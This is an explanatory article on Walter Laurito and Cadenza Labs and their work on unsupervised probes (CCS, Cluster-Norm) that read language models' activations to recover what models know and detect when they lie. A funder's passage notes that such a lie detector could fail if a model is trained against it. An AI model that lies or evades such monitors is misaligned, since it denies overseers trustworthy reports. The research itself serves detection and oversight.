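# Walter Laurito and Cadenza Labs on finding what language models know and when they lie

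## Who Laurito and Cadenza Labs are, and the method they set out to improve

Walter Laurito is an AI safety researcher who leads Cadenza Labs, a small group that studies what language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) know and how to tell when they lie. He is a PhD student at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and the FZI Research Center for Information Technology. He previously contributed to inspect_ai, a software library for evaluating AI models, at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the website of a lie detection contest he helps lead.

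The group formed around a single method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which researchers at UC Berkeley and Peking University introduced in 2022. CCS is a way to find a model's knowledge in its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. It needs no human labels for which statements are true. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to fix a known fault in CCS and similar methods, which often detect the most prominent feature in the data, whether or not it relates to truth.

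### From NotodAI to Cadenza Labs

Cadenza Labs began in the winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs junior researchers with established AI safety mentors. Four participants in alignment researcher John Wentworth's track decided to extend CCS. In an early 2023 forum post, *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, Kaarel Hänni, Laurito and colleagues described how they divided the work. Hänni was the theorist and main contributor of ideas. Laurito and Kay Kozaronek were the experimentalists and mostly deployed and ran the code. Georgios Kaklamanos wrote up the results.

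The four first called themselves NotodAI Research. Laurito later wrote in a forum comment that the group's new name was Cadenza Labs and that Hänni was its research lead, so Laurito became head of the group after it formed.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, gave the four their first grant in March 2023, $167,480 for six months of work on CCS. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published the reasons in *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations*. When that money ended in September, the group applied for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, hoping to pay five people for six months, or at least four people for three months. It received eight donations, and the amounts listed on Cadenza Labs' profile page total $7,710. The group wrote in its closing report to Manifund that the money had covered a stay for two people at FAR Labs,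 a research office in Berkeley, and some computing and conference costs.

The membership has turned over almost completely since then. On the 2024 paper, Laurito, Sharan Maiya and Grégoire Dhimoïla listed Cadenza Labs as an affiliation, while Hänni listed only Caltech. FZI also supported Laurito for part of that work. The Cadenza researchers who organised the 2026 contest were Laurito, Maiya, Kieron Kretschmar and Jord Nguyen. Of these, only Laurito was one of the original four members.

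### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally, whether or not it appears in the model's output. Paul Christiano and his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed the problem of eliciting it in a long report. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that people have no surefire way to understand the beliefs of the systems they train, so if a system ever knows something they do not, they cannot be sure of getting it out.

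Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They explained why simply asking a model a question may produce a false answer even when the model has the right information. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings is rewarded for whatever raters approve of, including errors they cannot detect. Burns and colleagues attributed the problem to the training objective rather than the model's ability, so they did not expect larger models to fix it.

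An alternative is to bypass the output and read the model's activations with a probe, a small classifier that extracts one property from them. Probes are usually supervised, meaning that people label a set of statements as true or false and the probe learns to reproduce the labels. This works only where people can supply good labels. Laurito and colleagues pointed out that human bias may distort the labels and that nobody knows the answer to some questions. They added that a language model represents both what people believe and its own knowledge, and that telling the two apart may require a method without human labels. If the labellers share a misconception, a supervised probe that reproduces their labels perfectly also learns the misconception.

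### Contrast-Consistent Search, step by step

Burns and colleagues started from the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, even when nobody knows which is true. CCS searches the activations for a direction with this property.

It begins with contrast pairs, two versions of one prompt that differ only in the answer given. For example, a prompt might ask whether the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative. One version, written x⁺, ends with the answer "positive", and the other, x⁻, ends with "negative". Exactly one of them is correct, and nobody has to label which one. The language model processes both versions, and the researcher records its activations at the final token (a word or piece of a word) without changing the model's weights.

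The two resulting vectors differ mainly in whether the text ends in "positive" or "negative" and in whether the statement is true or false. Only the second difference matters, but the first could easily obscure it. A probe that assigned probability 1 to every "positive" ending and 0 to every "negative" ending would be perfectly consistent and confident, but its output would not depend on the reviews at all. Burns and colleagues therefore normalize the two groups separately. They subtract the mean of all the x⁺ vectors from each x⁺ vector, do the same with the x⁻ vectors, and rescale both groups. Both groups then have a mean of zero, which removes the constant difference between the endings.

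The probe itself is linear. It multiplies the normalized vector φ(x) by a vector of weights θ, adds a constant b, and passes the result through the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

The result stands for the probability that x is true. Training adjusts θ and b so as to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all contrast pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

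confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to zero.

| p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | [0.9 − 0.9]² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | [0.5 − 0.5]² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | [0.9 − 0.1]² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |

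A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is consistent, and only the confidence loss penalizes it. The pair (0.9, 0.9), which rates both a statement and its negation as very likely, does badly on both terms. The confidence loss would not be enough by itself, because a probe that outputs 0 for both members of every pair has a confidence loss of 0, and only its consistency loss, which is 1, penalizes it.

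Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a new question, they averaged p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), two estimates of the same quantity that may differ. For example, if p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the average is 0.85.

The same paper contains a simpler method, Contrastive Representation Clustering via Top Principal Component, or CRC-TPC. It uses the same contrast pairs and normalization but has no training loss. It subtracts the normalized x⁻ vector from the normalized x⁺ vector for each pair, then takes the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most, as the knowledge direction. Pairs on one side of zero along this direction get one answer, and pairs on the other side get the opposite answer. The reasoning is that the members of a pair are nearly identical apart from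 their truth value, so once normalization has removed the effect of the wording, truth should account for most of the remaining variation.

Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true". In CCS, the pair (0.1, 0.9) has the same losses as (0.9, 0.1), so a probe that calls every true statement false can have as low a loss as one that gets them all right. In CRC-TPC, either end of the principal component could count as positive. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and reported the better one, so a reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. They also sketched a way to tell which end is which without labels. If two statements land on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the statement joining them with "and" must be false, and the side it lands on is the false side. This requires a model that can judge such compound statements.

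Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate and CRC-TPC 70.1%. The models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards particular answers, were 67.2% accurate, and a supervised probe was 83.7% accurate. Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd answers before the questions, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president of the United States in 1955. The accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, then fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may be due to the strangeness of the prompt rather than to the false answers. Researchers at EleutherAI, who worked with Laurito on a successor to CCS called VINC-S, described the effectiveness of CCS as highly variable across runs, datasets and models.

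Burns and colleagues noted that CCS can succeed only if the model is able to judge whether a statement is true and actually does so while reading it. They also acknowledged that they had not tried CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test.

### What the group proposed in 2023

Three joint documents from 2023 record what the group thought of all this, though none is a statement of Laurito's personal views. Hänni and three colleagues wrote the request for comments, Hänni wrote the theoretical post that followed, and the group submitted the funding application in its own name.

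The request for comments is mostly a list of possible extensions. One of the more developed proposals concerns the confidence loss, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. A model may have good reason to be uncertain, though, and should give "My next coin toss will land heads" a probability of 0.5. The group suggested replacing the term with additional rules of probability. Let P be "2+2=4" and Q be "cats are mammals". Exactly one of four combinations must hold (both true, only P, only Q, neither), so their probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that returned 0.5 for all four would give a total of 2, so this rule would exclude the lazy solution without pushing the probe towards false certainty. One reader thought this had a reasonable chance of working, but worried that models of the time might handle "and" and "or" too poorly for a linear probe to make use of them.

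The group also considered more modest changes, such as adding a few labelled statements like "1+1=2" and penalising a probe for answering differently when a question is reworded. It also wanted to run CCS on tasks at which larger models do worse than smaller ones. If the internal representation of truth also got worse with size, that would suggest that the larger model understands less; otherwise, the problem would more likely lie in the output.

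A language model can imitate many kinds of speaker. In a part of the post that the group credits to Hänni, he worries that CCS might recover the beliefs of a simulated speaker, such as a particular human or the scientific consensus, instead of the model's own. He suggested having a model write as North Korean state news, training a supervised probe for truth according to that source, and repeating this with other characters. If the simulated beliefs shared a recognisable form, one could check whether the direction found by CCS had that form too. The problem is still open in the 2024 paper, which states that its method does not separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge.

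The theoretical post, *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, dates from February 2023. In it, Hänni, writing for the team and two collaborators, Alex Mennen and June Ku, treated CCS as one case of a general procedure. The procedure is to write down the relations that a concept must satisfy, turn them into a loss, and search the model for a feature that satisfies them. He compared this to Ramsification, a technique from philosophy that gives meaning to a theory's undefined terms by choosing the meanings that make the theory's sentences as true as possible. For the concept of truth, those sentences are that a proposition and its negation have truth values adding up to one, and that one of the two is nearly certain.

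This approach is appealing because it requires fewer assumptions about how the model thinks. Nobody can label a model's utilities, but researchers can write down how utilities must behave and look for something that behaves that way. Hänni's other examples include conserved quantities in a model trained on physics, and the value of a position inside a game-playing agent, which should equal the value of the best option available from it. Members of the group later worked on the second idea with students. Hänni also recognized that a search for a model's preferences might find something that satisfies the axioms for rational preference but has nothing to do with what the model prefers, because those axioms hold for the expected value of any random quantity. He presented the framework as an interim report, before any of its new experiments had been run.

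By the time of the Manifund application in late 2023, the group's agenda had three parts: finding the natural units of a neural network's computation, developing unsupervised methods for locating important concepts, and understanding the cognition of language models more generally. Most of the effort went into the second part. The group had been working with EleutherAI on a software library for CCS. In September 2023, after that project shifted towards supervised probes, the group made its own copy of the library, saying that unsupervised probes have "more potential for solving the scalable oversight problem", the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. Unsupervised probes use no human answers, so they might still work on questions people can't answer, but the application includes no experiment on such questions.

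The group's foundational question was "Are we measuring what we think we're measuring?", and it planned to make CCS more robust before trying to answer it. Asked how the project might fail, the group conceded that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, could be doomed in general because the mechanisms might be too large and messy, or the representations too alien, to make sense of. It also said that features might not be directions in activation space, and that a language model might have no reason to connect its concepts to sentences in human language, and so would never form beliefs about what those sentences mean. The last possibility is the most damaging for CCS, because it removes the condition that Burns and colleagues had named: the model must evaluate the statement it reads.

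### Objections from readers and a funder

Months earlier, readers of the request for comments had questioned what CCS measures. One would have started by checking whether it tracks truth or something correlated with truth, and said their default assumption about machine learning papers was that "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring". Another suggested that the probe might be detecting how likely a completion is, which could work fairly well because correct answers are more common than wrong ones in ordinary dialogue. This reader wanted the probe tested on text that is neither true nor false, such as alternative endings to "Take me out to the ball".

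Burns and colleagues had some evidence against this. Probes trained on one dataset often worked on others with quite different answer words, so a quirk of a single dataset is an unlikely explanation. In one test they arranged the prompts so that a model's output carried little information about the answer, and CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for the output. So the probe was not simply copying the output. But all ten datasets consist of questions that people had already answered, and for such questions "true" and "what people would say" are nearly always the same. The objection still holds, and it is strongest for superhuman knowledge, the case the method was meant for.

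Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, had a different doubt, which Bergal and colleagues published with the award. He expected that even if the project went well, the detector would work only in the average case and would fail if a developer trained a model against it. The technique could therefore warn a laboratory that a system was deceptive but would not give it a way to fix the system. Larsen still thought slightly better monitoring was worth having, and references from Burns and Wentworth helped persuade him to back a team with no established research record.

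The most practical criticism was about the list of extensions. Many of them proposed trying a change and seeing whether accuracy went up, but a commenter on the post by Hänni and colleagues argued that a 5% gain would teach them very little about whether the approach had a future. It would be more useful to find a case where CCS fails completely and work out why, which labelled data could help with. If a probe fails even with plenty of labels, it cannot find the model's representation of truth, perhaps because that representation is not linear. If the probe works with labels, the representation is there, but the consistency conditions are too weak to single it out.

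Late in 2023 the group was still running the kind of experiments the commenter had warned about, such as averaging probes over several layers or prompts. The 2024 paper is closer to the advice. It starts from failures that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues deliberately produced in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), where adding an irrelevant word to each prompt was enough to lower CCS's accuracy to chance.

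## How Cluster-Norm removes distracting features

Cluster-Norm changes one step of CCS, the normalization before training the probe. Laurito and colleagues presented it in November 2024 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. They were responding to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research argued that a low CCS loss is not evidence that a probe has found knowledge.

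### Why a low loss does not identify knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, by detecting any feature that divides the questions into two groups. For example, h could be 1 when the prompt contains the word "Banana" and 0 when it contains the word "Shed". A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h then outputs (1, 0) for every "Banana" pair and (0, 1) for every "Shed" pair. In both cases the two probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero, so both parts of the loss are zero. The probe's final answer, the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), is h, so it depends only on which word is in the prompt, not on the question.

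A second theorem takes a trained probe and replaces both of its outputs p with 1 − p on every question where a different answer is wanted. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum was 0.1 too high and is now 0.1 too low, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01, while the averaged answer drops from 0.85 to 0.15. The original confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards only outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this downward bias and used a symmetric version that also rewards outputs near 1, which gives a confidence loss of 0.01 both before and after. With this version, one can therefore make any probe give any set of answers without changing its loss.

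Both theorems prove only that such probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that a linear probe might be unable to express them and that training might never reach them. The loss doesn't determine which of the many possible probes training produces, so the result depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation algorithm. They argued that in practice the probe detects whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which could be knowledge or something else.

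Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed. Like Hänni, they worried about simulated speakers, and they expected a model to represent the beliefs of many such speakers, each set as consistent as the model's own. They expected later unsupervised methods to have the same problem. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no technique that did reliably well on three realistic tests. Cluster-Norm is aimed at the narrower problem of prominent features unrelated to anyone's beliefs.

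### Why probes favour prominent features

Laurito and colleagues define a salient feature as a direction along which the data vary strongly, and they use a short identity to explain why CCS is drawn to such directions. For a given direction, let X be the projection of the normalized x⁺ vector onto it (how far the vector extends that way) and Y the projection of the normalized x⁻ vector. With E standing for the average over all pairs, the variance of the difference is

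Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] − (E[X] − E[Y])²

The last term is zero because normalization gives both groups a mean of zero. E[X²] and E[Y²] are large when the projections are large, which corresponds to confidence. −2E[XY] is positive when the two members of a pair tend to fall on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high confidence and consistency therefore has a high variance in the pair differences.

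Three made-up pairs show how the two quantities change together. The probabilities come from applying the sigmoid function directly to X and Y, and the loss is the original CCS loss.

| X, Y | (X − Y)² | p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −3 | 36 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.1, −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3, 3 | 0 | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.73 |

The identity makes the link plausible but does not prove it, because a probe can in principle also reach a low loss on a weak direction by scaling up its weights. For example, multiplying the weights by 30 turns projections of 0.1 and −0.1 into 3 and −3.

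Schouten and Bloem (2025) provide better evidence in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each part of the loss removed in turn. On film reviews, probes trained with only the consistency loss pointed almost entirely away from the directions of highest variance. Probes trained with only the confidence loss pointed towards them, with an average cosine similarity above 0.5 to the first principal component (1 would mean the same direction). Full CCS fell in between. Removing the confidence loss also reduced accuracy more than removing the consistency loss did.

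Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that when activations barely vary along a direction, every probability is close to 0.5, so each pair trivially adds up to about one. The confidence loss steers the probe away from these directions, but it also biases the probe towards high-variance ones, even when the feature that researchers want is less prominent.

This can happen even when nobody has added a distractor. COPA, one of their datasets, consists of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. The most consistent direction they found in it tracked whether the chosen answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the direction tracking truth was probably second.

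### How a shared word survives the subtraction

Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS often sorts questions by whether they contain "Banana" or "Shed". This is puzzling because both members of a contrast pair contain the same word, so subtracting x⁻ from x⁺ should cancel it. A probe that detected only the word would also give both members the same probability, which the consistency loss penalizes.

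Laurito and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. Their example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has one direction for "the word is Banana", one for "the answer is positive" and a third for the XOR of the two.

| End of the prompt | Word is "Banana" | Answer is "positive" | XOR |
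|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the "negative" row from the "positive" row removes the word's contribution. The answer contributes +1 to every difference, and Burns-Norm, the original normalization over the whole dataset, removes this constant. But the XOR contributes −1 to every "Banana" difference and +1 to every "Shed" difference. If the words are equally common, these values average to zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't change them. The probe from the first theorem follows this XOR direction, so it gives opposite outputs for the two members of each pair and sorts the pairs by word.

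Laurito and colleagues call a feature contrastive if it differs between the members of a pair, and they say that a shared feature such as the word induces a contrastive one. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed a similar ambiguity in their own results. In an experiment where each prompt reported a character's opinion, the probe seemed to predict the opinion. But they pointed out that it might only be detecting whether the opinion and the answer used the same word or different words, which is an XOR.

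Laurito and colleagues cite experimental evidence that models represent the XOR of two features, even when the pair is arbitrary. A result by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) may explain why. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, they proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer network with random weights very likely represents the AND of every pair of its input features in a form that a linear probe can read, provided that few features are active at once. XOR then follows, since a XOR b equals a + b − 2(a AND b). The proof concerns an idealized network with yes-or-no features, so it does not establish what happens in a language model. If the explanation is right, a probe can find a combination that the model never uses.

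### The algorithm

Cluster-Norm has five steps:

1. Run the language model on both members of every contrast pair and record the activations at the final token of one layer.
2. Average the two vectors of each pair.
3. Group the averages into clusters of similar pairs.
4. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the positive examples from each positive example and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the negative examples.
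5. Train CCS or CRC-TPC (the method that takes the direction of greatest variance) on the normalized vectors.

For their main model, Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues used layer 24, three quarters of the way through the network, because layers between the middle and the 90% mark had done best in preliminary tests. They clustered with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and determines their number automatically. This helps because a researcher who doesn't know what the distractors are can't say how many clusters to expect. They set the minimum cluster size to five and measured similarity by straight-line distance.

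Step 2 averages the two activations in each pair to preserve the difference between true and false statements. If the algorithm clustered individual activations, it might put true statements in one cluster and false ones in another, and subtracting each cluster's mean would then erase that difference. Every pair has one true member and one false member, and one "positive" ending and one "negative" ending, so their contributions to the average should be the same for every pair and therefore not affect the clustering. The average keeps in full what the two members share, including the distracting word, which cancels in their difference. Clustering the averages therefore sorts the pairs by that word, the feature that determines the sign of the XOR.

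Schouten and Bloem use the same geometry. They take the sum of each pair, which is twice the average, to represent what its members have in common. They try to find and rank every contrastive direction, whereas Laurito and colleagues try to remove the irrelevant ones before training.

Laurito and colleagues applied Cluster-Norm only to the training data and used Burns-Norm for the test data. They wanted a probe that generalizes, and a pair from an entirely different dataset might not belong to any of the clusters found in training. They thought the probe should correspond to a direction in the model's unaltered activations, not one that exists only after clustering. Using Burns-Norm also let them compare their results with those of Burns and colleagues.

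### A worked example

The example below uses hypothetical numbers and only centres them, subtracting means without dividing by standard deviations. Each pair difference has three parts: the syntax (which ending the prompt has), the knowledge (which answer is true) and the distractor (the XOR of word and ending). Each word appears in half the pairs, and "positive" is the true answer in half of the pairs containing each word.

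| Word | Difference before centring | Centred over all the data | Centred within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | (2, ±1, +3) | (0, ±1, +3) | (0, ±1, 0) |
| Shed | (2, ±1, −3) | (0, ±1, −3) | (0, ±1, 0) |

The mean over all the data is (2, 0, 0), so Burns-Norm removes only the syntax. The distractor then has a variance of 9 and the knowledge has a variance of 1, so CRC-TPC picks the distractor. If the clusters match the two words, their means are (2, 0, 3) and (2, 0, −3). Subtracting each cluster's mean removes both the syntax and the distractor, leaving only the knowledge.

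The clusters have to match the words closely. If a share r of a cluster's pairs contain "Banana", centring leaves the distractor with a variance of 9 × 4r(1 − r). At r = 0.95 this is 1.71, which is still more than the variance of the knowledge feature. With a distractor this strong, a cluster must be about 97% pure before knowledge becomes the more prominent feature. Distractors that vary gradually, with no gap between groups of pairs, would be harder to remove for the same reason.

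The distractor also returns at test time, because the test data get Burns-Norm. This does no harm in the example, where the distractor's direction is perpendicular to the probe's. A probe pointing along (0, 1, 0) outputs ±1 for a test difference of (0, ±1, ±3). In a real model, the two directions may not be perpendicular. If their cosine similarity were more than one third, the distractor's contribution would exceed 1 and determine the answer. Training can't correct for this, since Cluster-Norm has already removed the distractor from the training data.

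In Laurito and colleagues' derivation, Cluster-Norm also leaves in place the XOR of the word and the truth of the statement, which a model might represent. They class this term as related to knowledge, but a probe that followed it alone would label true and false statements correctly for one word and swap them for the other.

### When clustering erases the knowledge

The example assumed that both answers were equally common in each cluster. A short calculation, which is not in the paper by Laurito and colleagues, shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that "positive" is the true answer for a share q of a cluster's pairs. The knowledge part is then +1 for a share q and −1 for the rest, with a mean of 2q − 1. Centring leaves a variance of

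1 − (2q − 1)² = 4q(1 − q)

| Share q with "positive" as the true answer | Knowledge variance left |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 |

If a balanced dataset were split into one cluster of all the pairs whose answer is "positive" and another of all the rest, Cluster-Norm would erase the knowledge completely, whereas Burns-Norm would keep all of it. Very small clusters lose some knowledge by chance. In a cluster of five pairs drawn at random from a balanced dataset, 80% of the variance remains on average, and in one such cluster in 16, all five pairs have the same answer.

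The greater danger is that the clusters systematically line up with the right answer. Averaging hides which member of a pair is true, but it may not hide the answer itself. In the film review task, both members contain the same review, so a model may represent "this review is favourable" in both, and the average would keep it. Like the distractor, the truth of a completed prompt is a combination of features, because it depends on whether the ending matches the review's sentiment. Cluster-Norm removes combinations of the ending with whatever feature the clusters follow, so it keeps the knowledge only if the clusters follow the distracting word and not the review's sentiment. It therefore requires that the right answer not be prominent in what the pairs share, whereas the original method required knowledge to be the most prominent difference within pairs.

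Laurito and colleagues list as a limitation that the method relies on the average of each pair containing no information related to knowledge. They say this seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation. Schouten and Bloem's results give a reason to investigate. They used statements that place a city in a correct or incorrect country, along with their negations, and found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2-7b. One tracked whether the statement was true, one whether it contained a negation, and one whether the proposition would be true without the negation. The last property is the same for a statement and its negation, so it remains in the pair's average.

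Even if such a direction exists, HDBSCAN may not split the data along it, because other differences between the pairs may be much larger. A researcher can check this on a labelled dataset by counting how often each answer is correct within each cluster, but cannot do so for questions that nobody can answer.

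## What the experiments found, and how unsupervised probes have fared since

Laurito and colleagues tested Cluster-Norm by repeating experiments from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. In most of these experiments, they trained probes on an original prompt and on a modified prompt containing a distraction, and compared Burns-Norm with Cluster-Norm. They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, and fitted 50 probes in each setting to see how much the results varied. They used logistic regression, a supervised probe, as an upper bound.

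The main results come from layer 24 of Mistral-7B. To check them, the group repeated the first two experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B, at four depths in each network. All six models, including Mistral, were small even by the standards of 2024, when the results came out. The original experiments had centred on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

### Random words and a stated opinion

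The first experiment used film reviews, with one of two irrelevant words, such as "Banana" and "Shed", at the end of each prompt.

In the second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then included the review, Alice's verdict, and a question about the model's own opinion. Alice's verdict was random, so a probe that matched it would be right about half the time.

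| Experiment | Probe | Burns-Norm | Cluster-Norm | Supervised bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Stated opinion | CRC-TPC | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

With random words, Cluster-Norm closed about 60% of the gap to the supervised bound for CCS and 70% for CRC-TPC. Consistent with the theory, plots of the activations showed that the direction of greatest variance separated the two words under Burns-Norm, but favourable from unfavourable reviews under Cluster-Norm. Averaged over the six models, Cluster-Norm also performed better at every depth.

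This is close to the easiest case for the method, because the two words are equally common, have nothing to do with the reviews, and split the prompts cleanly into two groups. A probe is also unnecessary here, because Mistral-7B's own answers were 86% accurate when the prompt had no random word, better than either repaired probe.

The stated opinion is a more useful test because it misled the model too. The accuracy of Mistral-7B's own answers fell from 0.68 to 0.59 when the prompt included Alice's verdict, so CCS with Cluster-Norm, at 0.77, did clearly better than asking the model. Laurito and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing Alice's opinion. However, they also report that her opinion influenced only a few of the Burns-Norm probes on Mistral-7B, although most of those probes were near chance on the reviews. So it is unclear what the probes had detected, and Cluster-Norm may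 have removed something else as well. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, had found that unsupervised probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's verdict accurately.

CRC-TPC barely improved, and the group gives no reason. If the direction of greatest variance had simply been Alice's verdict, accuracy under Burns-Norm would have been about 0.5, but it was 0.68. Removing the verdict could therefore help less. Something else must account for most of the remaining gap to 0.85.

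The other models mostly showed the same pattern, with smaller gains than in the random word experiment. The exception was Phi-2, where probes did worse with Cluster-Norm than without it. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable in general, but their own figures barely support this. Phi-2's own answers on the plain film reviews were 84% accurate, while those of Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B were 51% accurate, and neither of those models was an outlier. Another possibility, which the group did not test, is that Phi-2's clusters correlated with the right answers, in which case Cluster-Norm would have erased part of the knowledge.

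### An implied opinion that misled the model but not the probes

A real dataset is unlikely to contain a distraction as obvious as "Alice thinks it is positive". In a third experiment, the model read examples of how Alice had answered, then had to choose between two topics for a new passage. Alice was right about every topic except companies, which she always got wrong. The prompt explained that she doesn't like capitalism. The final passage came without her answer, so a probe could match her view only if the model had inferred what she would say.

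Farquhar and colleagues found that almost half of their CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for everything else. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the failure on any of the three models they tried. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate even with Burns-Norm, and none consistently gave Alice's answer. CRC-TPC got every company question right.

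Mistral-7B's own answers did follow Alice. Their accuracy on company questions fell from 0.96 to 0.39, and the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's answers fell from 0.97 to 0.17. CCS was designed for this situation, and the original method handled it without Cluster-Norm.

The group thinks model size is the most likely reason for the different results. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Alice's implied opinion may not be prominent enough in the activations for a probe to pick up, whereas Chinchilla may represent it more clearly. If so, the problem would get worse as models grow, and good results on small models would be poor evidence about large ones. But nobody varied size alone, and the two teams also used different model families and probed them at different depths (layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla and three quarters of the way through Mistral-7B).

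Since the original method did not fail, the experiment could not show whether Cluster-Norm fixes this failure. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that it does, because Cluster-Norm does not remove combinations of truth and topic. Alice's implied opinion is such a combination, since it matches the truth on most topics and is the opposite of the truth on companies. A probe could therefore still learn her opinion even if the clusters perfectly separated companies from other topics.

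### Professor Smith and the limit of the method

The fourth experiment had no distractor. Its prompts asked whether an answer to a question was true, using questions from CommonClaim, many of which play on common misconceptions. The default prompt had no further instructions. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret claims literally and avoid popular myths. The "professor" prompt said that a Professor Smith had been given these same instructions and that the professor's responses would follow.

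| Prompt | CCS, Burns-Norm | CCS, Cluster-Norm | CRC-TPC, either normalization | Supervised bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Literal | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Professor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The choice of prompt changed the accuracy of CRC-TPC by 13 percentage points, and Cluster-Norm made almost no difference. The instructions are the same in every prompt of a given setting, so they do not divide the data into groups that clustering could find. If the professor prompt leads a model to represent what a careful expert would believe, those beliefs vary from claim to claim just as the model's own knowledge does, so normalization cannot separate the two.

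Laurito and colleagues interpret the result as a change in the knowledge feature itself. However, the supervised bound was 0.81 for all three prompts, so a linear probe trained with labels could detect the truth equally well each time. This suggests that the prompt may have changed only how prominent the truth was, and so how likely an unsupervised method was to find it. The accuracy of Mistral-7B's own answers moved the other way, falling from 0.72 with the default prompt to 0.65 with the professor prompt.

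Farquhar and colleagues had run this experiment on TruthfulQA, another dataset of common misconceptions. The Cadenza group preferred CommonClaim because many TruthfulQA questions seemed ambiguous. The group also tried TruthfulQA, but the probes varied too much to support a clear conclusion.

### An independent test

Canavan and colleagues, at the MATS programme and Anthropic, tested Cluster-Norm on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026. They gave the model school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked it to judge which solution was better. The prompt also said that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Cluster-Norm did not make CCS or CRC-TPC appreciably more accurate than Burns-Norm did.

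This result covers one model, one dataset and one distractor, and the researchers did not run Cluster-Norm on their other datasets. Still, the distractor is similar to Alice's stated opinion, where CCS had gained 21 points. Alice's verdict is always one of two words, so it sorts the prompts into two groups with different wording, whereas the professor's answer is a number that changes with every problem. This difference may matter because the model has to compare that number with both solutions to represent which one the professor favours, and the result may not form distinct clusters. Canavan and colleagues offer no explanation.

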